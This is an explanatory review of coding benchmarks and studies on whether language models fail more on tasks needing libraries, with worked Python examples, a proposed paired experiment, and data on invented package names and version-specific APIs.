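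The approach fails where the original library relies on compiled code, usually written in C, for heavy computation. Python executes the same work step by step and far more slowly. The *zerodep* module for PNG images is 7 to 45 times slower than the Pillow library, and its pure-Python encryption is at least 300 times slower than PyCryptodome. Ding and Stevens did not try to replace NumPy or PyTorch, because the value of those libraries comes from compiled code that makes full use of the hardware. This excludes much of the scientific and machine-learning work that is so prominent in the import counts.

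*zerodep* shows that serious code can run without any installed package, but not that such code resembles HumanEval. Thirteen of the modules exceed 800 lines, and for these a human developer always had to design the structure before the models could help. The work also required knowledge of third-party libraries, since a replacement has to behave like the original. When Ding and Stevens ran tests that the models had not seen during development, the module for the YAML file format passed all 67, but the one for retrying failed operations passed 7 of 36. The retry module's specification had left names and patterns of use open, and the model's choices differed from those in the tests.

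### Working hours and requests to models

Standalone functions' share of a codebase need not match their share of a developer's working hours. A programmer might write twenty small functions in the morning, then spend the afternoon finding out why a payment library rejects one request and fix it by changing a single line. The afternoon's work would have almost no effect on a count of functions.

Records of what programmers do in their editors come closer to measuring work. Microsoft researchers based the task categories in *DevBench* on more than a billion interactions with code-completion tools. One of its six categories is API use. To qualify, a category had to appear in at least 5 percent of the suggestions that developers seldom accepted, in at least four languages. Because that threshold is a minimum share of difficult cases, and the benchmark gives each category the same number of tasks,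 neither figure shows how much of all programming work uses APIs. API use also need not involve third-party libraries. The Python examples for this category are `inspect`, `weakref` and `csv`, all from the standard library.

If a score is meant to guide the choice of a model, the most relevant figure is the share of people's requests to models that are for standalone code. For *RealisticCodeBench*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that made *CoderEval*, looked for evidence in published code. Some programmers leave a comment such as "generated by ChatGPT" above code that a model wrote. The researchers searched GitHub for such comments in five programming languages, favouring well-regarded or well-documented projects, and collected more than 2,100 code samples.

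They then removed samples that were very simple, nearly identical to others or hard to test, which left 376. To make it harder for models to recall the originals, they rewrote the tasks and often changed the inputs and outputs. Thirteen engineers reviewed the rewritten tasks, and a task stayed in only if at least ten agreed that developers would realistically give it to a model. The engineers rejected one task that involved writing a custom logging class, because programmers would normally use an existing logging framework.

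This is better evidence of use than problems invented by researchers, but it cannot be used to estimate the share of programming that is standalone. The hard-to-test samples included code that connects a website's front end to its server and code that relies on external data, so removing them probably raised the share of self-contained work. The search also found only code that someone had kept, published and labelled, so it missed failed requests. If models failed more often on tasks that involved libraries or project context, those tasks would be underrepresented.

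The boundary between standalone and non-standalone code can also be blurred. One of the tasks asks for a function that rewrites a database query, replacing named placeholders with numbered ones. The reference solution imports only standard modules, so the function is standalone, but in its original project it prepared queries for asyncpg, a third-party database library that requires numbered placeholders.

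Larger collections of requests exist, but the available counts do not measure how often the requested code is standalone. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) identifies 587,568 conversations in which ChatGPT wrote code, 18.4 percent of the collection it draws on. That share measures how often people ask for code. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) examines code that six models wrote in answer to Stack Overflow questions. Between 52 and 59 percent of the distinct libraries each model imported were third-party, but a package that appeared in hundreds of answers counts the same as one that appeared once.

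### How coding agents change the mix

Chatbot users have to describe the task and paste in any relevant code, so self-contained functions are convenient to ask for. A coding agent works inside the project, with its files and installed libraries, so it is more natural to ask for a change to the software, such as adding a discount field to every invoice. One such change can involve several functions.

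A request that involves several functions is less likely to be entirely standalone than a single function is. For example, if 30 percent of functions were standalone and a change involved three functions chosen independently, all three would be standalone in only 2.7 percent of changes (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Functions in the same change tend to resemble each other, so the real figure would be higher, but still below 30 percent.

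*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by five coding agents. Of these, 21.8 percent added an import of a third-party library. The share was 38.1 percent for TypeScript and JavaScript combined, 26.6 percent for Python and 3.2 percent for Go, which has a strong standard library.

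These figures are minimums. Twist and Zhang counted only imports that the agent added, because the record of a change often omits the existing import lines. If an agent rewrites a Django page in a file that already imports Django, the change does not count as library use. Only 1.3 percent of the pull requests added a new dependency, so agents mostly worked with libraries that the project already had.

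The libraries also differed from those that lead the general import counts. Among the Python pull requests, 812 added an import of pytest and 125 added an import of NumPy, whereas NumPy was more than twice as common as pytest in the 2025 count of Python files. Part of the difference comes from counting new imports rather than all imports. But a benchmark of data science libraries, like a standalone benchmark, would be a poor sample of what these agents did.

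### What the share does to a ranking

The share of standalone work matters most when one model is better at standalone tasks and another is better at the rest. In a hypothetical example, if model A solves 90 percent of standalone tasks and 50 percent of other tasks, while model B solves 85 and 65 percent, A ranks first on a standalone benchmark.

For someone whose work is 30 percent standalone, the expected success rates are:

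A: 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62 percent

B: 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 65 = 71 percent

The ranking reverses, and B leads by nine points. If s is the standalone share, A's expected rate is 50 + 40s and B's is 65 + 20s. The two are equal when s = 0.75, and A leads above that.

| Standalone share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 65% |
| 30% | 62% | 71% |
| 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 90% | 85% |

A is the better choice only if more than three quarters of the work is standalone. B leads by 15 points on other tasks, three times A's 5-point lead on standalone tasks, so standalone tasks must be more than three times as common for A to come out ahead. A rough estimate of the share is therefore often enough. In this example, B is the better choice for anyone who is sure that less than half of their work is standalone. If A led on both kinds of task, it would be the better choice whatever the share.

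The scores for "other tasks" also depend on a further choice of weights, because they combine library use with project context. A data analyst who writes short pandas scripts needs help with libraries but little with project context, while a developer who maintains a company's invoicing system may need help mostly with project context. If B's lead came entirely from tasks with project context, it would be of little use to the analyst, even though hardly any of the analyst's work is standalone.

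## Do models fail more often when a library is required?

Language models mostly did worse on tasks that needed a library in studies from 2022 to 2024, but most models did slightly better on such tasks in a 2025 study. None of these studies gave a model the same task with and without a third-party library, so the results also reflect other differences between the tasks.

### ODEX: most of the drop comes before third-party code

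Wang and colleagues split the ODEX questions into 505 whose solutions use a library and 440 whose solutions use only Python's built-ins. In 2022 they tested three Codex models on both groups. The prompts included the import lines, so a model did not have to work out which library to load.

Every Codex model did worse on the library questions in all four languages people had asked them in. The table lists the models in order of release and shows how many percentage points lower each one's pass@1 was on those questions.

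| Language | Questions without / with a library | code-cushman-001 | code-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 209 / 230 | 16 | 14 | 20 |
| Spanish | 42 / 48 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Japanese | 51 / 113 | 14 | 24 | 39 |
| Russian | 138 / 114 | 26 | 26 | 31 |

The best model, code-davinci-002, has both the smallest gap (4 points) and the largest (39 points). These gaps come from the two smallest sets of questions, where the margin of error on a gap can reach 15 to 20 points. The questions also differ between languages, so the table can't show that a library is harder to use in Japanese than in Spanish.

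In three of the four languages, the gap was wider for the best model than for the weakest. Wang and colleagues concluded that the usual ways of improving models may not solve the problem of library code. But in English, the score on library questions grew by a larger proportion than the score on the other questions, even though the gap widened by four points. Between the weakest and the best model, the score rose from 24 to 38 percent on library questions and from 40 to 58 percent on the others.

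Other models did not follow the Codex trend. CodeGen, another model family in the study, had a gap of 19 points in English at 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 13 points at 6.1 billion. The gap shrank partly because the larger model did worse on questions without a library. *StarCoder* (2023) gives ODEX results for six models, including the two it introduced. StarCoderBase had the highest overall score and the smallest gap in English, at 12 points. The closely related StarCoder had the largest gap in Russian, at 30 points. All six models did worse on library questions in every language, but the gap did not consistently grow or shrink with overall skill.

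ODEX counts standard modules as libraries, and they make up 345 of the 610 library uses in its solutions. One of the most common is `re`, which searches text for patterns.

Code-davinci-002 solved 61 percent of the questions that needed no library. Averaging the published results for individual libraries, weighted by how often each library appears, gives a solve rate of about 36 percent for standard modules and 31 percent for third-party libraries. The solve rate therefore drops by about 25 points when a question needs a standard module, and by only about five more when it needs a third-party library. These averages are approximate because a question that uses two libraries counts twice.

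| Library | Kind | Questions | code-davinci-002 pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 440 | 61% |
| `random` | standard | 16 | 62% |
| `os` | standard | 42 | 43% |
| pandas | third-party | 81 | 39% |
| NumPy | third-party | 80 | 36% |
| `re` | standard | 62 | 36% |
| `urllib` | standard | 19 | 15% |
| Matplotlib | third-party | 22 | 9% |

The model did about as well with pandas and NumPy as with `re`, and the spread within third-party libraries and within standard ones was much larger than the difference between their averages. Difficulty for models is therefore almost as strong a reason to exclude `re` from a benchmark as to exclude third-party libraries.

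Unclear questions may also have contributed to the gap. When Wang and colleagues added one test case to each prompt, code-davinci-002's score on the English questions rose from 47 to 63 percent. Many of its earlier failures may therefore have come from ambiguity in the questions. A request to "combine the columns" of a pandas table is more ambiguous than a request to reverse a string. If the library questions were vaguer on the whole, some of the gap comes from that vagueness rather than from difficulty with libraries.

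### CoderEval: missing context counts as failure

Yu and colleagues found that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) solved 35.9 percent of the standalone Python functions in *CoderEval* on the first attempt and 15.5 percent of the rest. Two much smaller models, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder, also solved standalone functions at least twice as often as non-standalone ones. All three models are now several generations old.

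The prompts contained only a function's name, signature and description, without the project context. A model asked to write `amount_due` would have had to guess the names `self.total` and `self.paid`, as would a human programmer who could not open the file. The researchers had extracted this context from each project but deferred testing it in prompts to later work.

With that context missing, the 20-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of libraries. ChatGPT's results at each level of dependency are more informative. The middle column gives the number of problems at each level, inferred from the published percentages.

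| What the Python function needs | Problems | ChatGPT pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| built-ins only | 35 | 52.3% |
| the standard library | 28 | 15.4% |
| a public library | 21 | 21.4% |
| code in the same class | 55 | 8.7% |
| code elsewhere in the same file | 68 | 21.0% |
| code in another file | 23 | 9.6% |

ChatGPT did better on functions that need an installed public library but no project code than on those that need only the standard library. Without the public-library functions, its score on non-standalone functions would fall slightly, from 15.5 to 14.6 percent, so they did not cause its gap between standalone and non-standalone functions.

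The difference between 21.4 and 15.4 percent is too uncertain to show that public libraries are easier, because each figure is equivalent to solving between four and five problems. The other two models scored higher on standard-library functions than on public-library ones, with CodeGen at 12.5 percent and 4.8 percent respectively.

The larger drop, from 52.3 to 15.4 percent, is between functions that use only built-ins and functions that use the standard library. All three models scored lower on the standard-library functions in Python, as code-davinci-002 did on ODEX. The Java results don't show the same pattern. ChatGPT passed 71.6 percent of the Java functions that needed the standard library and 61.8 percent of those that needed only built-ins. Some of the Python drop may reflect which functions are in each group, since Yu and colleagues note that many of their standalone functions do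 simple jobs, such as turning an integer into a string.

All three models scored zero on the public-library Java problems, but that level and the same-file level together contain only about six Java problems.

*CodeBenchGen* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark, supplied the missing context by including the surrounding code in its prompts. It used GPT-4 to turn functions from GitHub into 1,931 problems that run without the rest of their projects. GPT-4 also wrote tests and replaced calls to outside services with simulated ones. GPT-4 itself and DeepSeek-Coder-33B both did worse on problems that imported a library, and worst on those that imported a third-party one.

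This is better evidence than *CoderEval* that models fail more often on problems that use third-party libraries, because the models could see the code around the missing function. But both models also did worse when the missing code was longer or contained more function calls. Xie and colleagues analyzed each factor separately, so if solutions that use third-party libraries tend to be longer or make more calls, the library result partly reflects those differences. Comparing library and non-library problems of the same length would have helped to separate the effects.

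### Code2Bench: library tasks come out slightly ahead

*Code2Bench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses functions from GitHub commits made between May and September 2025, after the training data for the models it tested had been collected. It sorts the Python functions into 217 that use only built-ins and 194 that also use a library. It excludes functions that depend on other project code, which avoids the main problem with *CoderEval*.

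For each function, a program generated about 500 varied inputs and recorded what the original code returned. A model's solution passed only if it matched the original on all of them. The ten models got these pass@1 scores:

| Model | Built-ins only | With a library | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 38.7% | −1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 36.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.6% | 36.6% | +2.0 |
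| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.4% | 37.6% | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.3% | 34.5% | +3.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 30.4% | 38.7% | +8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.8% | 32.5% | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 34.0% | +8.9 |
| Gemma 3n | 22.6% | 26.3% | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.3% | 16.5% | +2.2 |

Eight of the ten models did better on the library tasks than on the built-in tasks, and the average gain across all ten was 3.6 points. The other two, which had the highest scores on built-ins, did slightly worse with a library. Zhang and colleagues describe a "fundamental performance gap", in which models excel at using APIs but struggle to devise algorithms. The results don't firmly support that description, because no model solved even 40 percent of the library tasks, and for every model the 95 percent confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. The eight positive differences also aren't independent evidence, because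 all the models attempted the same tasks, and a few easy ones in the library set would have raised every model's score.

The choice of task set can still affect which model looks best. Mistral Small came sixth on the tasks with built-ins only and tied for first on the library tasks. Its exact rank is uncertain on both sets, because its intervals run from 24.4 to 36.9 percent on the first and from 32.5 to 45.9 percent on the second.

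#### The tasks without libraries have more branches

The two sets also differ in the amount of logic that the original functions contain. Zhang and colleagues measure this with cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. In a diagram where each step is a node and each possible move between steps is an edge, the complexity of one function is:

complexity = edges − nodes + 2

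For simple code, this equals one plus the number of decisions. The following function makes two decisions, so its complexity is 3:

```python
def shipping(total, member):
    if member:
        return 0
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Its diagram has six nodes (two decisions, three `return` lines and an exit) and seven edges, and 7 − 6 + 2 = 3.

Functions that used only built-ins had an average complexity of 5.3, compared with 2.6 for those that used a library. This means the first group averaged more than four decision points per function and the second fewer than two. The average lengths were similar, at 20.6 and 18.3 lines. The library tasks may therefore have been easier because they required less branching.

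Adjusting for complexity would not fully solve the problem, because using a library lowers a function's complexity. Adding up a list of prices with a hand-written loop raises the complexity by one. NumPy does the same job in a single call, and the loop inside NumPy doesn't count. Comparing functions of equal complexity would therefore compare plain code with library code that does more work. Library tasks have lower complexity partly because of which functions the researchers happened to collect, and partly because using a library does make code simpler.

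#### Other differences between the two sets

As in ODEX, the library set includes functions that need only a standard module. The instructions for choosing its tasks list `re` alongside NumPy and pandas, and one example of an easy task counts words with `Counter` from Python's `collections` module. The built-ins-only set excludes such functions, although they would be standalone in the sense used for HumanEval.

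The task descriptions also followed different rules. Those for library tasks named the required libraries and used exact types, such as a NumPy array. For the other tasks, the published template specifies language-neutral wording, such as "a sequence of numbers", and rules out naming Python's built-in operations. According to the paper's main text, however, these prompts use Python types like `list`. If the other prompts followed the template, the library prompts gave more help with the form of the solution.

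The scoring may also have been more lenient for library solutions. For results such as NumPy arrays, the instructions for writing the test software suggest `np.allclose`, which accepts small numerical differences. Ordinary Python values go through a general comparison function. Tolerance is often appropriate because two correct methods can round differently, but it could let a few more library solutions pass.

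The benchmark's third set, 249 Java functions that need no outside libraries, suggests how much the choice of tasks and language can affect scores. All ten models did better on these than on the Python functions that use only built-ins, by an average of 11 points. That is about three times the gap between the Python sets with and without libraries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Java's strict type rules help models avoid mistakes, but the Java functions are also simpler, with an average complexity of 3.6.

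The kinds of failure differed more clearly than the scores, so two sets of tasks can produce similar scores while exposing different weaknesses. On tasks with built-ins only, the most common failure was code that ran but gave wrong answers. On library tasks, crashes became a major obstacle, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to misuse of APIs. Near misses, which passed at least 98 percent of the tests but not all, made up 6.9 percent of attempts without a library and 4.6 percent with one.

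### Why these comparisons do not isolate third-party libraries

The three main benchmarks draw the line between their groups in different places, and in each case something else changes along with the library.

| Study | First group | Second group | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ODEX | built-ins only | standard or third-party libraries | the questions, and possibly how clear they are |
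| Yu and colleagues, *CoderEval* | built-ins and the standard library | third-party libraries or project code | whether the prompt contains what the solution needs |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Code2Bench* | built-ins only | standard or third-party libraries | complexity, descriptions and possibly the strictness of the tests |

Some benchmarks, such as HumanEval, exclude third-party libraries but allow the standard library. Testing the effect of that exclusion means comparing tasks that need a standard module with tasks that need an installed package. None of these comparisons does that, but the detailed results from the first two studies allow a rough version. On ODEX, code-davinci-002 scored about five points lower on tasks that need third-party libraries. On *CoderEval*, CodeGen scored about eight points lower on such tasks, PanGu-Coder scored almost the same on both kinds, and ChatGPT scored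 six points higher. The *CoderEval* figures are based on 49 problems.

This evidence is weak, but it fits better with the view that difficulty depends on the particular API than with the idea that models suddenly start failing when a package has to be installed. code-davinci-002 handled `urllib`, which comes with Python, much worse than pandas, which has to be installed separately.

### A paired experiment

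A better test would give each model the same task in two versions, one to solve in plain Python and one to solve with a library. For example, a program might need the average price in each category of goods. These two functions, written for illustration, give the same answer for an ordinary list of categories and prices:

```python
def average_plain(rows):
    groups = {}
    for category, price in rows:
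        groups.setdefault(category, []).append(price)
    return {c: sum(p) / len(p) for c, p in groups.items()}

def average_pandas(rows):
    df = pd.DataFrame(rows, columns=["category", "price"])
    return df.groupby("category")["price"].mean().to_dict()
```

Both versions of the task would have the same description, inputs and tests, and the tests would allow the same small rounding differences. The only change would be a line stating which tools the solution must use. If a model failed the pandas version more often, the wording of the task or the strictness of the tests could not explain it.

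A third version would separate standard modules from third-party packages. To find the median of a list, for instance, a model could sort the list and pick the middle value, call `statistics.median` from the standard library, or call `np.median` from NumPy. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of using any API, and comparing the last two would show the effect of going outside the standard library.

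#### Controlling what the model imports

The researchers would have to enforce the rule about tools, because models often use libraries that a task doesn't need. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) identified tasks that needed only the standard library, then checked which packages coding agents declared. Claude added at least one external package in 91.8 percent of these tasks, averaged across programming languages. Codex, which is now the name of OpenAI's coding agent, did this much less often in Python and JavaScript.

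*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that in 35 to 45 percent of the tasks where models imported NumPy, the reference solution did not use it. If an experiment compared a library version and a plain version of each task without forbidding libraries in the plain version, many of the "plain" solutions would use one. The results would then understate any difference between the versions.

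Running the plain version on a computer without third-party packages would prevent this. For the library version, the software would have to check that the solution calls the library, since a model could import pandas and then do all the work with a loop.

#### Fewer tasks can give a clearer answer

Pairing also makes small differences easier to detect. Imagine that a model attempts 200 tasks in both versions, with these results:

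| | Library version passes | Library version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain version passes** | 120 | 28 |
| **Plain version fails** | 12 | 40 |

The model passes 148 plain versions (74 percent) and 132 library versions (66 percent), a gap of 8 points. With two unrelated sets of 200 tasks, the margin of error on that gap would be about 9 points either way, so the gap could easily be due to chance. In the paired design, the 160 tasks with the same result in both versions don't affect the gap. It comes from the 28 tasks the model passes only in the plain version and the 12 it passes only in the library version. Pairing reduces the margin to about 6 points, so the same scores give reasonable evidence of a real difference.

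#### What the gap would mean

The difference between a model's scores on the library and plain versions of the same tasks would combine two opposite effects. Using a library leaves less code to get wrong, but it also requires the model to know the library's API. If a model scored the same on both versions, both effects might still be large and cancel out. Reporting results by the length of the plain solution would help separate them. When the plain solution is as short as the library one, the library saves little work, so any gap is more likely to reflect knowledge of the API.

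Some library tasks have no sensible version without the library. Ding and Stevens did not measure how often models fail with the packages they replaced, but their *zerodep* modules could be used to build pairs of tasks with and without a library. Tasks that use larger libraries are harder to pair. A TensorFlow task without TensorFlow could require the model to write much of a machine-learning library, and a Django task without Django would be a different piece of software. A paired experiment would therefore be most informative about tasks for which a library is convenient but not indispensable.

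### Recent studies that come close

Several studies have held the task fixed while changing something about the library. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks written around functions that 21 Python libraries had added or changed since the end of 2023, and gives models varying amounts of information about those functions. It also checks that each solution calls the intended function, a control that a paired experiment needs.

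Their main test used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a fairly small model from 2024, on 1,670 tasks. The model solved 71.4 percent when given full information about the function, including examples and its source code. This result does not show how often models fail at library tasks in general, because the researchers kept only tasks that the model had failed three times without that information. Every task also requires a library, so there is no version without one for comparison.

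Another approach keeps a library's behaviour but changes its names. *SE-Bench* (2026) wraps NumPy in a new package called `zwc`, gives selected functions nonsense names, translates the documentation to match, and sets trivial coding problems. If a model solves a problem with NumPy but not with `zwc`, the problem is evidently within its ability and the difficulty lies in the unfamiliar names.

*When Language Model Meets Private Library* (2022) used this idea earlier, replacing the pandas and NumPy keywords in existing problems by hand to create the imaginary libraries Monkey and BeatNum. *ToolCoder* (2023) used the resulting sets, which have 101 problems each, alongside the originals. Each problem is therefore paired with a version that differs in whether the library's names are familiar. But both versions require a library, so the comparison measures the effect of familiarity rather than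 the effect of requiring a library.

*To See is Not to Master* (2026) tests models on two specialised libraries, numba-cuda and ndonnx, and also on HumanEval and MBPP, which don't require third-party libraries. The problems differ between the sets, however, so a difference in scores could again come from the problems rather than the library requirement. Besides pass@k, the paper reports exec@k, which counts a solution as successful if it runs on the test inputs without an error, even if the answer is wrong. Comparing the two measures separates crashes from mistakes in logic, which would be useful in a paired experiment.

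Researchers could extend the renamed-library method by also asking for a plain-Python solution to each NumPy problem. Comparing results on the plain and NumPy versions would show how models do when they have to use a familiar library, while comparing the NumPy and renamed versions would show how much of their success depends on having seen the library's names before.

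## What must a model know to use a library that plain Python does not teach?

Using a library correctly takes more than knowing Python's grammar. The same line of code can affect a Python list and a NumPy array differently, some libraries delay computation until a program needs the result, and programmers have to learn most function names one at a time. Python's standard library presents many of the same difficulties, so a standalone benchmark could test for them. If it doesn't, the gap comes from the problems its makers chose rather than from the exclusion of third-party libraries.

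### When the same syntax means something else

In Python, `prices[:2]` is a slice that selects the first two items of `prices`. Slicing a list makes a copy:

```python
prices = [10, 20, 30, 40]
first = prices[:2]
first[0] = 99
print(prices)    # [10, 20, 30, 40]
```

The second line builds a new list containing 10 and 20. The third line replaces the 10 in the new list with 99, which leaves the original unchanged.

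In the NumPy version, only the first line is different:

```python
prices = np.array([10, 20, 30, 40])
first = prices[:2]
first[0] = 99
print(prices)    # [99 20 30 40]
```

The second line creates a view, an array that shares the original's memory. The third line writes 99 into that shared memory, so the original changes too. According to NumPy's *Copies and views*, this kind of slicing always creates a view. Selecting the same two numbers with a list of positions, `prices[[0, 1]]`, always creates a copy.

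Python programmers often write `prices[:]` to copy a list before changing it. If `prices` is a NumPy array, the slice shares the original's data, so changing one changes the other. A function that relies on `prices[:]` to make a copy can therefore return the right answer and still corrupt its caller's data, and a test that checks only the returned value would miss this.

The documentation gives the rule but doesn't show how often models break it. Models have probably seen the rule explained many times, because views are a central feature of NumPy. A pass rate on NumPy tasks doesn't measure how often they break it either, because it combines failures caused by an unexpected view with all other failures.

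A standalone benchmark could test the general idea, because Python has a built-in type that creates views of raw bytes:

```python
data = bytearray(b"abcd")
part = memoryview(data)[:2]
part[0] = 122
```

The last line changes `data` to `zbcd`, since 122 is the code for the letter z. A model that predicts this understands that a slice can share memory. To use NumPy, it would still need to know which operations create views and which create copies.

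### Code that runs later, or only once

Django represents a set of database records with an object called a queryset. This code prints the totals of up to ten unpaid invoices:

```python
unpaid = Invoice.objects.filter(paid=False)
batch = unpaid[:10]
for invoice in batch:
    print(invoice.total)
```

The first line only describes a query, although it looks as if it fetches the invoices. Django's *QuerySet API reference* explains that nothing reaches the database until the program evaluates the queryset. The slice in the second line adds a limit to the query, which runs when the loop starts.

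If a customer pays between the second and third lines, the loop leaves out that invoice. Error handling around the first line won't catch a database failure, because the error occurs in the loop. Small changes to the code can also change when the query runs. In Django, `unpaid[:10]` normally returns another unevaluated queryset, but `unpaid[:10:2]`, which takes every second invoice, runs the query at once and returns a list.

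Python has its own objects that delay work, such as generators, which produce values one at a time on request. Brahman and Mahoor's `running_sum` problem tests this behaviour. A generator is used up after one pass, but a Django queryset keeps its results after the first loop, so looping over it again doesn't need another query. A model can learn from generators that work can be delayed, but not what triggers it in Django.

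TensorFlow has a different trap. Its `tf.function` tool converts a Python function into a graph, a fixed plan of calculations that can run faster. The following code is adapted from an example in the documentation of TensorFlow:

```python
def double(a):
    print("running")
    return a + a

fast_double = tf.function(double)
fast_double(tf.constant(1))    # prints "running", returns 2
fast_double(tf.constant(2))    # prints nothing, returns 4
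```

On the first call, TensorFlow runs the Python code and records its own operations, here the addition, in a graph. This is called tracing. On the second call, it runs the graph instead of the Python code. The `print` line is ordinary Python, so the graph doesn't contain it.

Both calls return the right number, so a test of the results would pass. Problems appear when a program depends on a side effect, something a function does besides returning a value, such as counting calls or adding to a list. TensorFlow's *Better performance with tf.function* advises against relying on Python side effects and warns that the conversion turns the results of ordinary Python and NumPy calls into constants. A random number drawn with Python's `random` module would therefore stay the same in every later call that reused the graph.

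TensorFlow has a debugging setting that makes it run the Python code every time. A call counter works correctly while this setting is on, but stops counting when the programmer turns it off.

The standard library's `functools.cache` behaves similarly. It stores a function's results, so a `print` inside the function runs only on the first call with each argument. A cached version of `double` would print twice when called with 1 and then 2, but the TensorFlow version prints once. A standalone problem could test whether a model can predict that side effects will be skipped, but not whether it can apply TensorFlow's rule for when they are.

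### Names that follow no rule

A programmer can join two sets of data end to end with `np.concatenate` in NumPy, `pd.concat` in pandas or `torch.cat` in PyTorch. Python's grammar does not determine which name belongs to which library. If a model used the pandas name in NumPy and wrote `np.concat`, the program would crash in NumPy 1 but run in NumPy 2, which added that name.

Package names are no easier to deduce. The command `pip install scikit-learn` installs a package that programs load with `import sklearn`.

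#### Invented packages

A model that doesn't know a package's name may invent a plausible one. In the main study of this problem, *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Invented names made up an average of 5.2 percent of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open-source ones. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

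In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked every suspicious name against the package collections PyPI and npm.

| Model | Invented share of Python package mentions | Invented share of JavaScript package mentions | Python answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
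| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

Across both languages, the rates ranged from 3.6 to 5.0 percent of mentions, about the level of the best commercial models in the earlier study. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five models with open weights, was no longer far behind the others. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5 percent of the prompts.

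These rates may understate the problem for new questions, because the prompts had been public since January 2025 and may have been in the models' training data. They also apply to models that answered without looking anything up. Smaller models can do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that 24.7 percent of the Python packages they named did not exist.

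These errors are hard to measure because correct names can look wrong. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct imports as invented because the import name differed from the package name. Fixing this and several smaller mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. In the study of eight models, a checker that failed to recognise standard-library modules would have raised the average from 24.7 to 32.3 percent.

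Churilov found 104 nonexistent package names that all five of his models produced, and 54 of those differ from a real package's name by a single character. He suggests that the models may have learned them from tutorials that refer to packages informally, or extended a naming convention too far.

A user can also lead a model into the error. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes natural inventions, which a model produces unprompted, from induced ones, where the prompt names a package that doesn't exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with a prompt saying that the user needed to load settings from a file with a fictitious npm package. Sixteen went along, and one of them gave an installation command, sample code and a security tip. One prompt can't establish a general rate, but the result shows that fluent instructions are poor evidence that a package exists.

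A wrong package name can do more harm than a wrong function name. Anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, so an attacker can upload malicious code under a name that models tend to invent. Churilov found that about 1 percent of the invented names had been registered within six months, at least one of them with malware.

A standalone benchmark can't test whether a model can choose a package that exists and does the job, because that choice arises only when a program can use third-party code. Python's standard library has a few hundred modules, all already installed, while PyPI has about 857,000 registered names.

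#### Invented and misplaced functions

When models make mistakes with a library, they seem to choose the wrong real function more often than they make one up. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) concluded this in *LibEvoBench* after testing 13 models on their knowledge of PyTorch, NumPy and the scientific computing library SciPy. In some tasks, the model had to supply a missing call in real code or name a function from its description. The researchers compared each answer with records of what every version of the library contained.

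Models had more trouble with parameters. When a model had to list all of a function's parameters from memory, 7 to 42 percent of those it gave did not appear in any recorded version, depending on the model and library. Some of these may still work, because certain functions accept parameters that their signatures don't list. Programmers also normally specify only the parameters they need, and the models made fewer such errors when they did the same.

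A wrong name often causes a crash, which fits with the crashes Zhang and colleagues saw on library tasks. But the standard library's names and conventions are also arbitrary. Python parses JSON text with `json.loads`, while JavaScript uses `JSON.parse`. The call `random.randint(1, 6)` can return 6, but `range(1, 6)` stops at 5. A standalone benchmark that covered more of the standard library would catch many such errors.

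### The right answer depends on the version

A correct call in one version of a library can be wrong in another, and projects often keep old versions for years. Cipollone and colleagues collected about 70,000 requirements lists from GitHub and found that many projects specified versions well behind the latest release.

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, wrote 328 Python problems about changes in 26 libraries. Each prompt states which version to use, and the tests run with that version installed. One problem asks for a violin plot, a chart that shows how values are distributed, drawn with version 0.13.0 of the seaborn library. GPT-4o-mini wrote:

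```python
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)
```

By that version, seaborn's developers had deprecated the option `bw`, which controls how smooth the shape is, meaning that they discouraged its use and had replaced it with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The solution failed because the test specifically rejects `bw`, not because the program crashed. Libraries often keep a deprecated option working for a while, so some code that fails a version benchmark may still run.

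OpenAI's o1 scored highest when models answered in one attempt, at 51.2 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were all within three points. These models are now old, and every problem concerns a change that can break code, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a current model fails at ordinary library work. The library versions came out between 2014 and 2023, early enough for most of the models to have seen them in training, so the difficulty was picking the right version's rules from several that a model had probably seen.

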